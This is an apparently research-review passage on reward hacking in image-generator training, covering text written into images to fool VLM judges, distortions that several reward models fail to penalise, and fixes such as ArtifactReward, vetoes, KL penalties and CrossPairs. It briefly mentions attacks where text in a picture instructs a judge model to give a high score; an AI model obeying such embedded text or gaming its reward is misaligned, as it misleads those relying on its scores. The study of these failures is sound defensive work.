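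Warning the judge helped very little. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that do not affect the match, and the average gain from a printed instruction fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%. When they asked it to reason step by step, the gain was 6.0%. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models. *QuISE* (2026) proposes a defence but still treats the problem as unsolved. It also surveys attacks that go further, including some in which text in the picture replaces the model's task with a new instruction. If the model is a judge, that instruction could be to give a high score.

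Another option is to change the image encoder. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) introduces "dyslexic" versions of CLIP that are less sensitive to writing in images and need no retraining. They improved robustness by up to 19.6% on a set of photographs with misleading text, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed high. A judge built on one of these encoders would suit prompts about turtles but would be a poor choice for prompts that ask for a street sign with a particular name.

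### Unrequested text in later training

No published experiment appears to have repeated the counting test with a recent VLM as the judge, but several reports describe similar behavior. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and it adds a separate penalty for it. Wang and colleagues describe RLRF, a 2025 method for training models that draw with vector-graphics code. Its policy sometimes inserted the prompt as a text element instead of drawing the scene, which closely resembles what happened with the turtles.

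The best numbers come from Wang and colleagues' own comparison, which also covers models with further training. One of these, DiffusionOPD, learned by imitating three specialist generators, which were trained with rewards from an object detector, OCR software and PickScore respectively. On the same prompts, DiffusionOPD wrote part of the prompt in 218 of 4,899 images, about ten times the original model's 21. Flow-OPD, another combined model, did so in 66.

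This increase doesn't show that the generator was exploiting a judge, because the OCR reward is given for writing words. The generator may have learned to write and then done it where it wasn't wanted. A second test supports that explanation. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that sound like slogans and 100 that describe scenes with nothing to write on, and generated four images for each. A faster version of DiffusionOPD repeated prompt words in 78% of the slogan images, compared with 17% for a similarly accelerated version of the original model. Neither model repeated prompt words in any of the 400 images of described scenes, and "six turtles" is much more like a description than a slogan.

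Their measure is also too strict to detect the original exploit. It counts an image only if the OCR software finds two adjacent content words or six consecutive characters from the prompt. For the prompt "six turtles", the text "sixx ttutttas" meets neither condition.

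## Distorted images that several reward models accept

An object detector that counts turtles would not reward a picture of eight turtles for having the word "six" written above them. One way to fix an exploited reward is therefore to replace it or combine it with rewards that make different mistakes. This fails if the rewards have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of image that two or more reward models misjudge. Hong and colleagues reported an example in January 2026. The image generators they trained on quite different rewards all produced extra limbs, fused bodies and impossible objects.

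### One generator, four reward settings

Hong and colleagues trained four copies of Janus-Pro, an open model that produces an image as a sequence of tokens. Three copies were each trained on a single reward: HPS, the CLIP-based model of human preference; Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt; or ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth was trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training covered the prompts three times, or about 3,000 steps. In the HPS run, the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200, so the published curves stop there. Hong and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but other scores had fallen before it.

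Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised the HPS score and Aesthetic Score, which predicts attractiveness, but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA, a model that rates image quality. Three broader scores (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave smaller, steadier gains.

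A higher score from a reward model that wasn't used in training can also be misleading. When Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on Grounding DINO also raised the ORM score. Both models reward recognisable objects, so one is a weak check on the other.

The style of the images depended on the reward. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colour, and the saturation remained when Grounding DINO was added. Grounding DINO and ORM produced bare scenes with the requested objects in the middle, where a detector can easily recognise them. Each style reflects the bias of a particular reward, and a different reward could in principle correct it.

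Unlike the other failures, the distortions appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show impossible tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A preference model, a detector and a prompt checker all gave high scores to generators that made such pictures, as would be expected if all three missed the same flaws.

But Janus-Pro may have drawn extra limbs before training too, and nobody counted distorted images at the start and end of each run. On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o grades the images, realism scores rose for the smaller generator (1 billion parameters) under all four settings. For the larger one, they fell under HPS and Grounding DINO and rose under the other two. So the rewards clearly failed to remove the distortions, but the evidence that training made them more common is much weaker.

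### A direct test of the reward models

To test the reward models separately from training, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had labeled one clean and the other distorted. A reward model earned a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
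|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | .68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | .65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | .58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | .56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | .53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | .51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | .42 |

HPS and DeQA do about as well as chance. If HPS ignored distortions completely, a split at least as uneven as 108 to 94 would still occur about a third of the time. Aesthetic Score does worse than chance, since random choices would produce a split as uneven as the one it produced only about one time in fifty. Something that often accompanies distortion, perhaps strong colour or a busy composition, seems to raise its score.

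Models with accuracies near .5 can also behave very differently. HPS always scores one image higher, often the wrong one. ORM, Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward are usually right when they score the two images differently. ORM ties on 149 pairs and scores the clean image higher on 74% of the remaining 53. The figure is 78% for both Grounding DINO and UnifiedReward.

If distorted and undistorted images score the same, training still doesn't discourage the distortion. Distorted images can even become more common, like the plausible failures in the earlier robot example, because a warped racket that the detector recognises scores higher than a picture with no racket.

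The totals alone establish an overlap for only two of the models. Grounding DINO gave tied scores on 143 of the 202 pairs and ORM on 149, so at least 90 pairs must have tied under both. In three of the four published examples, Grounding DINO and ORM both scored the two images equally, and HPS scored the distorted one higher. In the fourth, Grounding DINO tied, while HPS and ORM both scored the distorted image higher. Four chosen examples can't establish a rate, but they show that several reward models can fail to penalise the same distorted image.

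### What averaging can and cannot correct

Suppose a generator can produce four kinds of image and trains on the average of a preference score and a detector score. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Preference | Detector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound picture | .70 | .80 | .75 |
| Garish colours, one object missing | .90 | .40 | .65 |
| All objects present, bare scene | .40 | .90 | .65 |
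| Person with an extra arm | .75 | .80 | .775 |

The preference score alone favours the garish picture, and the detector alone favours the bare one. Their average puts the sound picture above both, since the two rewards err in opposite directions. But the picture with an extra arm still has the highest average, because the detector misses the arm and the preference score slightly favours the picture. At an optimization pressure (1/β) of 50, its lead of .025 over the sound picture would multiply the ratio of extra-arm pictures to sound ones by about 3.5. Using the lower of the two scores instead of the average would not help, since the extra-arm picture would get .75 and the sound picture .70.

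The same point holds for any number of rewards. If each of k rewards has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

Adding rewards shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With a correlation of .5, two rewards reduce the variance to .75v and ten reduce it to .55v, but adding more can never bring it below .5v. A new reward is most useful when it detects something that the others miss. If a third model gave the picture with the extra arm .30 and the other three pictures .80, the averages would be .62 for the picture with the extra arm and .77 for the sound picture.

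There is good evidence that combining rewards helps when their errors differ. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator, with a preference model and a VLM that worked through a checklist of each prompt's requirements. A VLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared the results with images from the untrained generator. The generator trained on preference alone won 51% of these comparisons, almost no improvement, and the one trained on the checklist alone won 37%. The generator trained on both won 59%. Adding a checklist for unwanted additions, used only on prompts that called for strict adherence, raised this to 64%.

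Combined rewards also need balancing. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained one generator on PickScore and a text-recognition (OCR) reward together. Text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained generator's 21.70. Training had increased the combined reward almost entirely by improving the text.

Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images. With the larger Janus-Pro, T2I-R1 scored .59 for realism, barely above ORM's .58. The four rewards gave little protection against distorted images because none specifically measured distortion.

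### A reward for the missing error

Hong and colleagues therefore built one that does, called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open chat VLM, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. With p(yes) and p(no) for the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) ).

The VLM's parameters stay fixed, and only the prompt changes. The search starts with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts and tests it on about 200 labelled images. A language model examines some of the VLM's mistakes and proposes new prompts. The search keeps the best few and repeats the process. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

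ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, with 2 ties, for an accuracy of .80. Much of its advantage comes from rarely giving both images the same score. UnifiedReward was almost as accurate on the pairs where it did not tie, which suggests that some reward models use scales that are too coarse, in addition to being poor at detecting distortions. Accuracy may be lower than .80 on new images, because Hong and colleagues don't mention keeping the test pairs separate from the images used to choose the wording.

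Added to each training reward, ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism scores in every setting:

| Training reward | Small model | With ArtifactReward | Large model | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | .36 | – | .55 | – |
| HPS | .45 | .58 | .47 | .66 |
| Grounding DINO | .41 | .56 | .52 | .63 |
| ORM | .48 | .56 | .58 | .64 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | .48 | .58 | .57 | .65 |
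| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | .49 | .56 | .59 | .65 |

HPS with ArtifactReward produced more realistic images than T2I-R1's four rewards without ArtifactReward. The images matched their prompts about as well as before or better, so the generator had not simply left out difficult objects. The judge's aesthetic scores fell in most settings, however. Under HPS, the larger model's score fell from .65 to .58, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

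All of these scores come from models. GPT-4o and Qwen belong to different families, so they are less likely to share an error, but GPT-4o is still a VLM, and its question is much like the one used in ArtifactReward. The study's other two benchmarks rely on fine-tuned models. People labelled the 202 pairs, but nobody counted distortions in the trained generators' images, so the true reduction is unknown.

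ArtifactReward could also be hacked. It scored the distorted image higher in 39 pairs, and a generator could learn to produce more of whatever those images contain. A generator could also exploit the exception for surreal elements in ArtifactReward's prompt, since a human body with a bear's head might pass as fantasy art. And because the question doesn't include the user's prompt, an empty but realistic picture should score well, so preventing such pictures depends on the other reward. These weaknesses don't seem to have outweighed the benefit in the published runs, but longer training or a larger weight on ArtifactReward would be a harder test.

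### Using a detector as a veto

How a detector is used in the reward can matter as much as its accuracy. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* compared two ways of using detectors for known faults. The researchers first examined 205 failures of their trained generator and found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled text and a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They then wrote questions for a VLM to answer about whether an image had these faults.

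One run added a point for passing the detectors, as a separate reward. Another used the detectors only as a veto. With z for the preference score after subtracting the average, and v equal to 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the veto replaces z by

z − v · max(z, 0).

A faulty picture thus loses any above-average preference score, and a sound picture gets no bonus. The generator trained with the veto won 63% of comparisons with the untrained generator, while the one trained with the detectors as an added reward won 53%. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 57% and 42%, so adding the detectors as a reward made the generator worse than no training. A second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed on the direction in both cases.

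The researchers' explanation is that a generator can earn an added reward by learning to satisfy the detector, whereas a veto gives no extra reward. They didn't test this directly, and the added reward may instead have drawn optimization away from the other rewards, since it had the same weight as each of them. Still, the result is a reason to try ArtifactReward as a veto.

This is also one of the few projects that tested its final generators with people. On Arena, a site where users compare images without knowing which model made them, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 and the original scored 1133. Under the usual Elo formula, that 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. A version trained without the hack detectors scored 1190, and the margins of error are about 13 points. The votes therefore support combining preference with checklists, but they can't show whether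 the veto improved anything.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Training can use a KL penalty to limit how far the generator moves from its starting point, instead of changing the reward. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used method for training image generators by reinforcement learning, tested each of three rewards with and without this penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One of them, the GenEval reward, uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. Image quality was measured by the DeQA score on a separate set of prompts, where the generator scored 4.07 before reinforcement learning.

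| Reward | Before training | After, no penalty | After, with penalty | Quality, no penalty | Quality, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | .63 | .95 | .95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | .59 | .93 | .92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

With the GenEval reward, the penalty prevented nearly all of the loss in quality without lowering the reward. Most of what makes a picture look good doesn't affect a detector's score, and the exponential tilt preserves the relative probabilities of images with equal rewards. Without the penalty, training can change those visual features as it changes the network to raise the detector's score.

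The penalty also preserves flaws that the generator already had, such as extra limbs, if they don't lower the reward. It therefore suits a good generator with a narrow reward, but would be a poor remedy for a generator like Janus-Pro if its distortions predate training. *Flow-GRPO* also reports that the penalty slows training and that some prompts still occasionally lead to reward hacking.

With PickScore as the reward, measured quality didn't fall even without the penalty, but variety did. Different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. These quality scores are a weak test for distortion, though, since DeQA did no better than chance on the 202 pairs. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3, a closely related generator, on PickScore with the same algorithm, and 12 expert raters judged its image quality to be lower than the untrained generator's. The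 definition of quality explicitly included structural coherence and the absence of distortions.

Mao and colleagues found the KL penalty much less useful than *Flow-GRPO* had. In their experiment, it held PickScore to 21.84, barely above the initial 21.70, and the images still looked worse than those from their own method. The difference is probably due to how they set the penalty, which they describe as sensitive because a large one blocks learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking. Their run of 1,000 iterations may also have been too short for a method that learns more slowly.

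People have also confirmed that the gains from the GenEval reward are largely real. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested the public Flow-GRPO generator on 398 new prompts and had people label the results. A single image from the trained generator was correct as often as at least one of three images from the untrained generator. For prompts that specified a position, the trained generator was correct 92% of the time, while eight images from the untrained generator included a correct one for only 52% of prompts. A detector can therefore be a sound reward for how objects are arranged even if it fails to detect how badly they are drawn.

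Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, restrict the preference reward in a different way, applying it only to the middle denoising steps. They argue that crediting every step with the final score encourages shortcuts, because early steps are mostly noise and late ones can only exaggerate details. At equal Aesthetic Score, their generator did better than others on automatic measures of fidelity and diversity, but these comparisons again involved no human judges.

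### Correcting the reward during training

A better reward model can also replace the old one before training starts. *HPSv3++* (2026) trained two copies of the generator Qwen-Image with identical settings, one with HPSv3 as the reward and one with its own improved version. Twelve people compared the results on 100 prompts and chose the images from the copy trained with the improved version 77.5% of the time. The comparison didn't include the untrained generator, so both copies could in principle have become worse than the original.

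Training keeps producing new kinds of image, so an alternative is to keep correcting the reward model on the generator's latest output. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on video with Wan2.1, a generator of 1.3 billion parameters. Its reward model takes as input the generator's internal, compressed representation of the video while it still contains noise, which avoids having to decode it. This differs from a VLM that scores finished frames, but the test is still informative because it compares a fixed reward model with updated ones on the same generator.

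With the reward fixed, the mean reward rose from .64 to .74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28% and a measure of image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Frame-to-frame consistency improved slightly, which could be mistaken for progress without the motion figures. This run included a term that kept the generator close to real videos. Without it, the videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

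Updating the reward was not enough. In one version, the reward model continually learned to score preferred real videos above the generator's current ones, while the generator tried to reach a fixed high score. The share of moving videos rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, and then fell to between 17% and 19%. The generator could never reach its target, so training kept pushing it to find other ways to raise the score.

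The stable version, CORE, made three main changes:

- The generator stops gaining once its video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt. In later tests this was already true in 44% of its updates.
- The reward model also learns to rank good real videos above poor real ones, so it can't succeed merely by telling real from generated.
- A further term keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of real ones.

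At step 600, 87% of the videos still moved, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the untrained generator. The stability is more convincing than the improvement, because the image quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.4, and two runs with the same features in an appendix averaged only 81.0 and 81.4 at step 600. Su and colleagues used automatic scores throughout.

Mao and colleagues did something similar for images and had people rate the results. Their program compares the average reward of generated images with that of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, the program treats this as a sign of hacking and trains the reward model to score the reference images above them. Training on PickScore then continues with the corrected reward model.

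The corrected version reached a final PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 reached with a fixed reward, but raters preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons between the two. This is the strongest human evidence among these studies that a repair reduced hacking. The repair was incomplete, because the corrected version's image quality still tended to be lower than the untrained generator's, although raters preferred its aesthetics 72.6% of the time.

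In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the preference model with a small classifier trained to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier used features from DINOv2, a network that extracts visual features without using text, and its output served as the reward. People now preferred the trained generator to the untrained one in aesthetics, image quality and prompt match, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics.

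Both experiments depend on reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image. The reward model therefore learns to treat Qwen-Image's output as correct, including any malformed hands or objects in it.

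## Why image reward models share blind spots

The distorted images in the previous section got high scores from a preference model, an object detector and a fine-tuned VLM. Image reward models also share weaknesses on simpler tasks, such as telling which of two objects is on the left. They share these weaknesses partly because many of them are built from the same few networks and trained on the same kind of human judgments.

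### One image, two descriptions

The usual test of a preference model gives it two images for one prompt and checks whether it prefers the one that people chose. A high score doesn't show that the model understood the prompt, because people may have chosen the prettier image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, by four researchers at Stanford, turns the test around. It keeps the image x fixed and compares a true description c⁺ with a false one c⁻. The model passes if

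r(x, c⁺) > r(x, c⁻).

Both scores concern the same picture, so its beauty, style and flaws can't decide the result. Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers built these pairs from existing datasets. WhatsUp and part of CVBench test whether a model can tell where objects are. Winoground uses descriptions that arrange the same things differently. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps details in a correct caption. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the true description.

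| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (WhatsUp) | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Position (CVBench) | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 |
| Arrangement (Winoground) | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Counting (CVBench) | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| Swapped details (SugarCrepe) | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| Added details (SugarCrepe) | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 |

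All four models are good at recognizing what is in a picture but can barely tell where it is. They count little better than chance on CVBench but much better on CountBench, where the counts go up to ten.

Models with near-chance scores may still fail on different images. Two models that guess independently would disagree on half of the pairs. But combining the models still wouldn't help much, because their individual scores contain almost no signal for averaging to bring out.

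Shared blind spots also make these models less useful as independent checks. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the average of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward as an external measure of image generators. That average would probably not detect it if training caused a generator to start putting objects on the wrong side of the picture.

### What preference training costs

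HPSv3, which uses a chat VLM instead of CLIP, does much better on position, scoring 85.9% on WhatsUp. But its visual skill is well below that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM it was built from, according to the Stanford researchers. The researchers scored Qwen by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the description and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HPSv3 | Change in points |
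|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 56.6 | 66.8 | +10.2 |
| Average of eight visual tests | 89.4 | 76.5 | −12.9 |
| Winoground | 83.4 | 66.9 | −16.6 |
| WhatsUp | 97.0 | 85.9 | −11.0 |
| Swapped details (SugarCrepe) | 95.7 | 72.1 | −23.5 |
| Added details (SugarCrepe) | 98.3 | 79.9 | −18.5 |
| Counting (CVBench) | 70.5 | 62.7 | −7.8 |
| Counting (CountBench) | 85.9 | 87.2 | +1.2 |

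On added details, HPSv3 even does worse than plain CLIP.

However, some of the difference in this comparison may be between two generations of Qwen. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) and the model's page from its publisher, MizzenAI (2025), both list the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the starting point.

The Stanford researchers' own training runs give cleaner evidence because they tested each VLM before and after training. Training Qwen3-2B on human preferences raised its preference accuracy from 55.3% to 66.3% but lowered its average on the visual tests from 85.4% to 78.4%. The visual test average of SmolVLM2, a VLM with a different design, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. The loss is real, but about 7 points may be a better estimate than 13.

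In these runs, the VLM's image encoder stayed frozen. Training changed only the last nine layers of the language model and a new output layer that produces the score. The reward model therefore had the same visual information after training as before, but used it less well.

### Learning beauty instead of correctness

The researchers blame the preference data. The two images in a pair often differ in both beauty and correctness, so a model can predict people's choices from beauty alone. To see how, split the reward into a part a that depends only on the image and a remainder m that depends on how the image fits the prompt:

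r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c).

If people preferred image x₁ to image x₂, Bradley–Terry training raises the difference

[ a(x₁) − a(x₂) ] + [ m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c) ].

If the preferred image in a training pair has the right number of cups but is also sharper and better lit, a reward model can learn to reward sharpness without counting the cups. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove this shortcut, and HPSv3 is weak on the visual tests despite its 1.3 million training pairs.

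Training fewer parameters didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and also tried training only the last four layers. Both methods preserved slightly more visual skill, but the resulting models predicted preferences less well. Stopping training early would have preserved less visual skill, since early versions of the reward model did worse on the visual tests than later ones.

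Weight merging averages the parameters of the original and the trained model. On the visual tests, the merged models scored lower than a simple average of the two models' scores, especially when the mixture was mostly the original. The theory behind merging predicts good results only on the training task, which here was predicting preferences, so it doesn't cover the visual tests.

Another method trained the VLM's probability of answering "Yes" instead of adding an output layer. It lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points but kept most of the visual skill. This suggests that the new output layer causes some of the loss in visual skill, because it starts from random values and has to learn from preference pairs alone which visual information matters. That would also explain why the early versions did so badly.

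### CrossPairs

The researchers' solution, *CrossPairs*, uses the format of their test as training data. Each pair contains one image with a true and a false description, so the training difference becomes

[ a(x) − a(x) ] + [ m(x, c⁺) − m(x, c⁻) ].

The first bracket is zero, and the model can improve only through the second. The researchers made most of the false descriptions by rule, swapping the properties of two objects, turning "left" into "right" or changing a count by one. Their final mixture had 37,444 CrossPairs and 119,765 ordinary preference pairs. The ordinary pairs still train the model on what people find attractive.

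With Qwen3-2B, adding CrossPairs brought the visual average back up from 78.4% to 85.3%, almost exactly where it had started, and preference accuracy stayed at 66.3%. But the recovery was uneven. Counting accuracy on CVBench rose to 71.7%, well above the original VLM's 60.4%, while Winoground recovered only partly. Accuracy on CVBench's position questions was 87.3% for the original VLM, 78.9% without CrossPairs, and only 74.5% with them.

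Keeping the image fixed rules out shortcuts based on beauty, but not ones based on wording. If false descriptions tend to sound odd, a model can reject them without looking at the picture. The best evidence against this explanation is that CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0% on MJ-Bench, where people labelled which of two generated images better fits the same prompt. Accuracy improved even on prompts about actions, which the rules for making false descriptions had not targeted.

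About half of the visual gain seems to come from the added data and half from the pair format. Using the same datasets for ordinary question-answering training alongside preference training gave a visual average of 82.2%.

### Better images, but limited evidence of exploitation

The improved reward also led to better images. The researchers first used it for best-of-n selection and checked the chosen images with GenEval's object detector. With n = 50, the CrossPairs reward reached 64.5% on SD-Turbo, a fast open generator, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the next best. On FLUX.1-Schnell, another fast open generator, it reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for plain CLIP, the next best.

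*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports average GenEval gains of 4.0% from best-of-n selection and 5.5% from reinforcement learning. Judging by the published best-of-n scores, the 4.0% is in percentage points and is the average lead over all competing rewards. The lead over the strongest competitor was about half as large.

Some of the weaker rewards stopped helping as n grew. CLIP's result on SD-Turbo fell from 57.8% at n = 30 to 57.3% at n = 50, and PickScore's result on FLUX.1-Schnell barely changed after n = 16. Both fit the pattern that Gao and colleagues found in text.

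Reinforcement learning showed a much larger effect. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately with two reward models that differed only in whether their training data included CrossPairs. The generator's GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 iterations with the CrossPairs reward model, but fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the other. An aesthetic predictor gave images from both generators the same average score, 6.42, so aesthetic scores alone would not have revealed the accuracy gap of more than 20 points.

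In best-of-n selection, by contrast, leaving out CrossPairs made only a small and inconsistent difference. Choosing the best of 50 images moves a generator at most about 2.9 nats from its starting point, but reinforcement learning can move it much further.

The 61.5% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers generated images in only ten steps and without the usual guidance toward the prompt, and they say these settings produce poor samples. *Flow-GRPO* measured 63% for the same generator before any reinforcement learning, so the training may have partly recovered quality lost to these settings.

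The fall from 46% to 39% is the closest this study comes to showing reward hacking. A measure independent of the reward got worse, which meets half of the definition. But the paper doesn't report how the reward changed during that run, or whether one kind of error, such as wrong positions, became more common. Accuracy could also have drifted downward simply because the reward didn't penalize the loss.

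When a prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, a generator trained with the HPSv3 reward model produced a photorealistic portrait on black. The researchers say this generator tends toward conventionally attractive, photorealistic faces whatever the prompt. If so, the generator would be exploiting a bias in the reward, but they show only examples and don't report how often this happens.

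### Captions as lists of words

Preference training can't be the main reason that HPSv2 and PickScore fail on position, because CLIP, from which both descend, is already near chance. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, trace the weakness to the way CLIP learns. Its *contrastive training* takes a batch of captioned images and teaches the networks to match each image with its own caption. For image i, it minimizes

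−log( exp(s(i, i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/T) ),

where s(i, j) is the similarity of image i to caption j, and T is a scaling constant. A second term does the same for each caption.

The other captions in a batch usually describe quite different scenes. To match a picture with "the horse is eating the grass" instead of captions about kitchens and trains, a model only needs to detect a horse and some grass. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", and such captions are rare on web pages.

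Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models use word order by shuffling the words of captions in two standard image-search datasets. Most models still found the right images almost as often. Neither the training nor the usual evaluation required models to use word order, so high scores on such searches had hidden this weakness.

In one test, models had to choose between a true description of an image and one with two parts swapped, such as the horse and the grass. CLIP was right for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs. BLIP, which ImageReward is built on, was right for 66% and 56%. The gap was much larger for matching properties to the right objects, where BLIP scored 88% and CLIP 62%. Similarly, ImageReward handled SugarCrepe's swapped details far better than HPSv2 or PickScore, which are built on CLIP.

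Their remedy resembles CrossPairs. They added captions with altered word order to each batch, along with very similar images, so that recognising the objects was no longer enough. Accuracy on relations and properties improved substantially. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that the problem appears only when CLIP compares images with text, not within either kind of data alone.

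### Different images with almost the same encoding

A reward model can also inherit a weakness from its image encoder. If the encoder turns two different pictures into the same vector, a reward model that receives only this vector can't distinguish them, and more preference data won't help while the encoder stays frozen.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such cases, which it calls *CLIP-blind pairs*. The researchers used CLIP and DINOv2, which learns without text, to compare photographs. They kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above .95 in CLIP but below .6 in DINOv2. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly.

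A VLM got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, and both scored far below people. These models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The researchers grouped the errors into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, position and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-type models clearly improved on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. The patterns that were hard for CLIP were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two chat VLMs that use CLIP's encoder, with correlations above .7. This is consistent with the chat models inheriting CLIP's weaknesses, but with only nine patterns, a measured correlation of .7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .9. Because the researchers deliberately chose image pairs that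 confuse CLIP, the benchmark doesn't measure how common these errors are in ordinary images.

More recent work suggests that the encoder causes only a minority of errors. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained small probes to test whether a VLM's internal features contain the colour, material or shape that the model gets wrong. They estimate that the necessary information was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

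The two findings are compatible because CLIP-blind pairs are a selected set of encoder failures, and a chat VLM receives more detailed features than the single summary vector used to find them. But if the encoder passes on most of the information, a shared encoder can't fully explain shared errors. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that a VLM can also fail to recognise a concept that both its vision and language networks represent, if the concept is missing from the paired data that connects them. Models with different encoders could then share an error because their training data have the same gaps.

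### How often different models make the same error

In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 17,056 questions about photographs. They counted a question as failed if a model got it wrong all three times. When they compared two models, both failed 32 to 37% of the questions that at least one failed. If the models failed independently, each would have to fail nearly half of all questions to overlap that much. Some overlap is inevitable, though, because some questions are harder for every model.

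GPT-5 sorted model errors into 12 categories, and when two models failed the same question, their errors fell into the same category 71 to 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than the figures suggest, because questions about counting tend to produce counting errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found similar agreement among 24 models on harder visual tasks. It sorted failures by 11 causes, and on tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models shared the same cause. But two models that both misjudge depth can still give different answers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) has a few examples of stronger agreement, in which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer.

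*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that errors on college-level questions were highly correlated between VLMs with the same architecture, but not between those with different architectures. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models from two separate families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, nevertheless had trouble with the same 3D tasks, and suggests their similar image encoders as a possible reason. In contrast, *SEAM* (2025) found that models agreed with each other much less when they received a problem as an image than when they received the same problem as text.

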